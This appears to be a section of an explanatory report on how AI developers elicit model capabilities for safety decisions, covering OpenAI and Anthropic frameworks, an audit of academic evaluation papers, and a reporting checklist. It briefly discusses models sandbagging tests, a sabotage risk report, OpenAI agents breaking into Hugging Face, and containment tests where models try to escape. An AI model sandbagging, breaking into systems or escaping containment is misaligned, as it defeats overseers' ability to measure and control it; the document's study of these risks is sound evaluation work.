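OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area of danger. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. OpenAI says it tests models during development and before release to measure the full extent of their capabilities.

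OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes this description and objects that the whole point of such tests is to establish an upper bound. OpenAI's description is accurate, but a company that admits its score is a lower bound has to explain how it gets from that score to a decision that the model is safe to release. An explicit margin would be one way to do this.

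OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a two-part approach to repeated testing. A growing set of automated evaluations keeps up with frequent model updates, some of which need no major new training run, and experts do occasional "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. The deep dives have to include fresh elicitation, because an automated test that reuses last year's scaffold would repeat, for every model, the mistake that held down GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

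If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI suggests either using an elicitation method that overcomes it or setting a conservative upper bound based on the results that aren't sandbagged. The second option assumes that testers can tell which results are sandbagged, which the testers in the auditing exercise by Taylor and colleagues mostly couldn't do.

| Policy | Elicitation effort | Margin | When to test or report again |
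|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Best known techniques, up to 1% of training cost | Sixfold in effective compute | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | What a realistic attacker could do, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | No number; informal forecasts and some headroom for theft and fine-tuning | Tests at a fourfold increase or after six months of new methods |
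| Anthropic, 2026 | No set standard | No number | Risk Reports every three to six months, with earlier analyses for some models |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Enough to measure the full extent of capabilities | A conservative upper bound is one option if a model may be sandbagging | Tests during development and for each covered release |

Google DeepMind's published approach, discussed earlier, resembles Anthropic's 2025 rule in tying the effort to a realistic attacker.

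### When a developer can't rule out the threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach one of its capability thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling out this ability was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

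The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed if the evidence had been inadequate. Anthropic didn't do so, but it did produce much the same kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. The report gave outsiders something to examine in case the judgement was wrong.

OpenAI has more than once assigned the higher level before it had proof. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, based on further evidence and evaluations, the company believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

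The precaution of assuming the higher level turned out to be correct for Astra. If OpenAI had assumed the lower level until it had proof, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker rules for most of August. One case isn't enough to tell how often such precautions are false alarms, and nobody has published a definite answer on whether the precaution was needed for ChatGPT Agent.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so the halt can be short. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face and Astra had neared the Critical level. Constantin also reported that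 OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. This figure helps in estimating the burden of an alarm, because it is the overhead of part of one developer's safeguards once that developer can no longer argue that its models are too weak to do harm.

The evidence for Critical has since become more direct. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. OpenAI says the model helped its researchers find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI had rated its previous cyber model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High.

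Successes on real software need no allowance for under-elicitation. They don't by themselves meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, because it requires a model to work without human intervention and researchers took part in this work. The counts also come from the company selling the model, although Mozilla classified the Firefox flaws as high severity and has begun releasing fixes.

OpenAI's later decisions rely more on containment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. Each review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

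Elicitation still matters at this stage, but now for testing containment. OpenAI has its strongest models work in teams to try to reach the internet or escape their test environment. If testers draw out too little of the models' ability, the containment will look stronger than it is.

### Company frameworks and the law

Since Anthropic released the first version of its framework, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to GovAI. GovAI also says the frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

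That history is a reason for reviewers to read the policies closely. Where a legal duty to elicit rests on a company's own framework, the company can comply fully even if the framework sets no minimum effort and no margin.

The voluntary policy may also be the wrong document for judging legal compliance. Anthropic says it uses separate compliance frameworks for laws, such as SB 53, that set their own definitions and thresholds. A reviewer should check which document governs the test in question, and compare the two if they differ.

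### What academic papers leave out

Developers and governments also draw on academic studies of what AI can do. *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026 and revised in September, audited how well such studies describe what they tested. Its search found 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 18,574 were papers that evaluated a named language model on a practical task. Most of these papers were in medicine or a mixed category of other research, and the rest were in law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

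The audit measured how far behind these papers were with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. The lag is the score of the best publicly available model at the time of the test minus the score of the strongest model in the paper. Among 12,668 papers with enough information, the median lag was 10.45 points, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about 4 points a year.

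The estimated lag depends heavily on the assumed test date. Most papers didn't say when their tests took place, so the audit assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay gives a median lag of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. In the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but they are the only ones whose lag can be calculated without assuming a date, and they suggest a much smaller typical lag than the headline figure. In all these estimates, the typical paper tested a model behind the best available.

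The findings on disclosure don't depend on that assumption. The audit could read the full text of 4,766 papers.

| What the paper stated | Share of papers to which it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether a reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Only 5% of coding papers gave a date, compared with 28% of medical papers. Abstracts reported less than full texts did. Only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. The share of papers that stated every setting rose to 3.0% in 2026.

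Papers report the model version more often than the settings. *Frontier Lag* cites an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. Papers outside leading journals can omit even the version. *Frontier Lag*'s own audit found that about 5% of the 2026 papers had GPT-3.5 or an older model as their strongest, but most of these named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

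Readers of the abstracts would often miss these limits. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) stated their conclusions about AI in general. Testing one model without tools gives only a lower bound on what that model can do, so a paper can't conclude from such a test that "AI" is unable to do the task.

*Frontier Lag* doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because nobody re-ran the tests. It also found no evidence that negative papers had tested weaker models than positive ones. The models in negative papers were stronger by 0.29 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A language model extracted the data, and human coders checked a sample. The search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topics where the audit could estimate its coverage.

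To illustrate how omissions can add up, the audit follows a score on SWE-bench Verified down from 80.8% to 9.9% through nine weaker set-ups. The drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because six of the steps are estimates from loosely comparable results and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

Developers' own reports aren't clearly improving either. According to the 2026 AI Index, which the audit cites, the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 over that index's past two releases. The transparency index covers far more than elicitation, but the budgets and run counts that McFadyen and colleagues found missing from published evaluations also suggest limited transparency.

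### A reviewer's checklist

As a remedy, *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompts and sampling settings. A report that supports a safety decision also has to connect those settings to an actor, a threshold and a date, which the list below adds.

| Item | What the report must state | What a gap in the report could hide |
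|---|---|---|
| Claim | The actor's access, money, skill and time, and what the actor supposedly can't do | A test of amateurs used to reassure readers about states |
| Model version | The exact version and test date, and any later change to the model | Results from an earlier or weaker version |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters were on, and how often the model refused during the test | Refusals counted as inability |
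| Scaffold | Tools, memory, prompts and reasoning setting, and which alternatives the testers tried | A fault that one other scaffold would have exposed |
| Budget | The token cap, the curve up to it and the share of failed runs that reached it | A score that was still rising |
| Attempts | Runs per task, rules for resubmitting and any feedback on correctness | Lucky successes, or help the actor wouldn't have |
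| Fine-tuning | The data, method, cost and result of each stage, or a statement that there was none | No evidence about actors who can train the model |
| Failure review | Counts of spurious, real and tradeoff failures, and of cheating, with the score under each scoring rule | A choice of rule that decides the result |
| Checks | What a second team achieved and how much of a planted ability the testers recovered | A procedure that nobody has tested |
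| Margin | The threshold, the interval around the score and each allowance for later gains | A pass that depends on one optimistic number |
| Next test | The date on which the result expires, and the events that would bring it forward | An old result used for a changed situation |

Some of these details are sensitive, especially in biology. A developer can withhold the tasks and training data and still report the budget, the number of runs and the refusal rate. Anthropic has promised to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports and to aim to give a brief reason. Reviewers could ask for the same whenever a developer omits an item on the list.

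A developer can report the most important numbers in a short paragraph. For the invented model with a 20-hour threshold, the developer might write that testers ran the final version without safeguards on 3 March, with five runs per task and 50 million tokens per run, and that the model refused in 2 of 400 runs. The developer would then multiply the upper end of the interval, 12 hours, by 1.3 for the second team's gain and by 1.22 for three months of new techniques, which gives about 19 hours. The next test would start on 1 May, and the current result would expire on 3 June.
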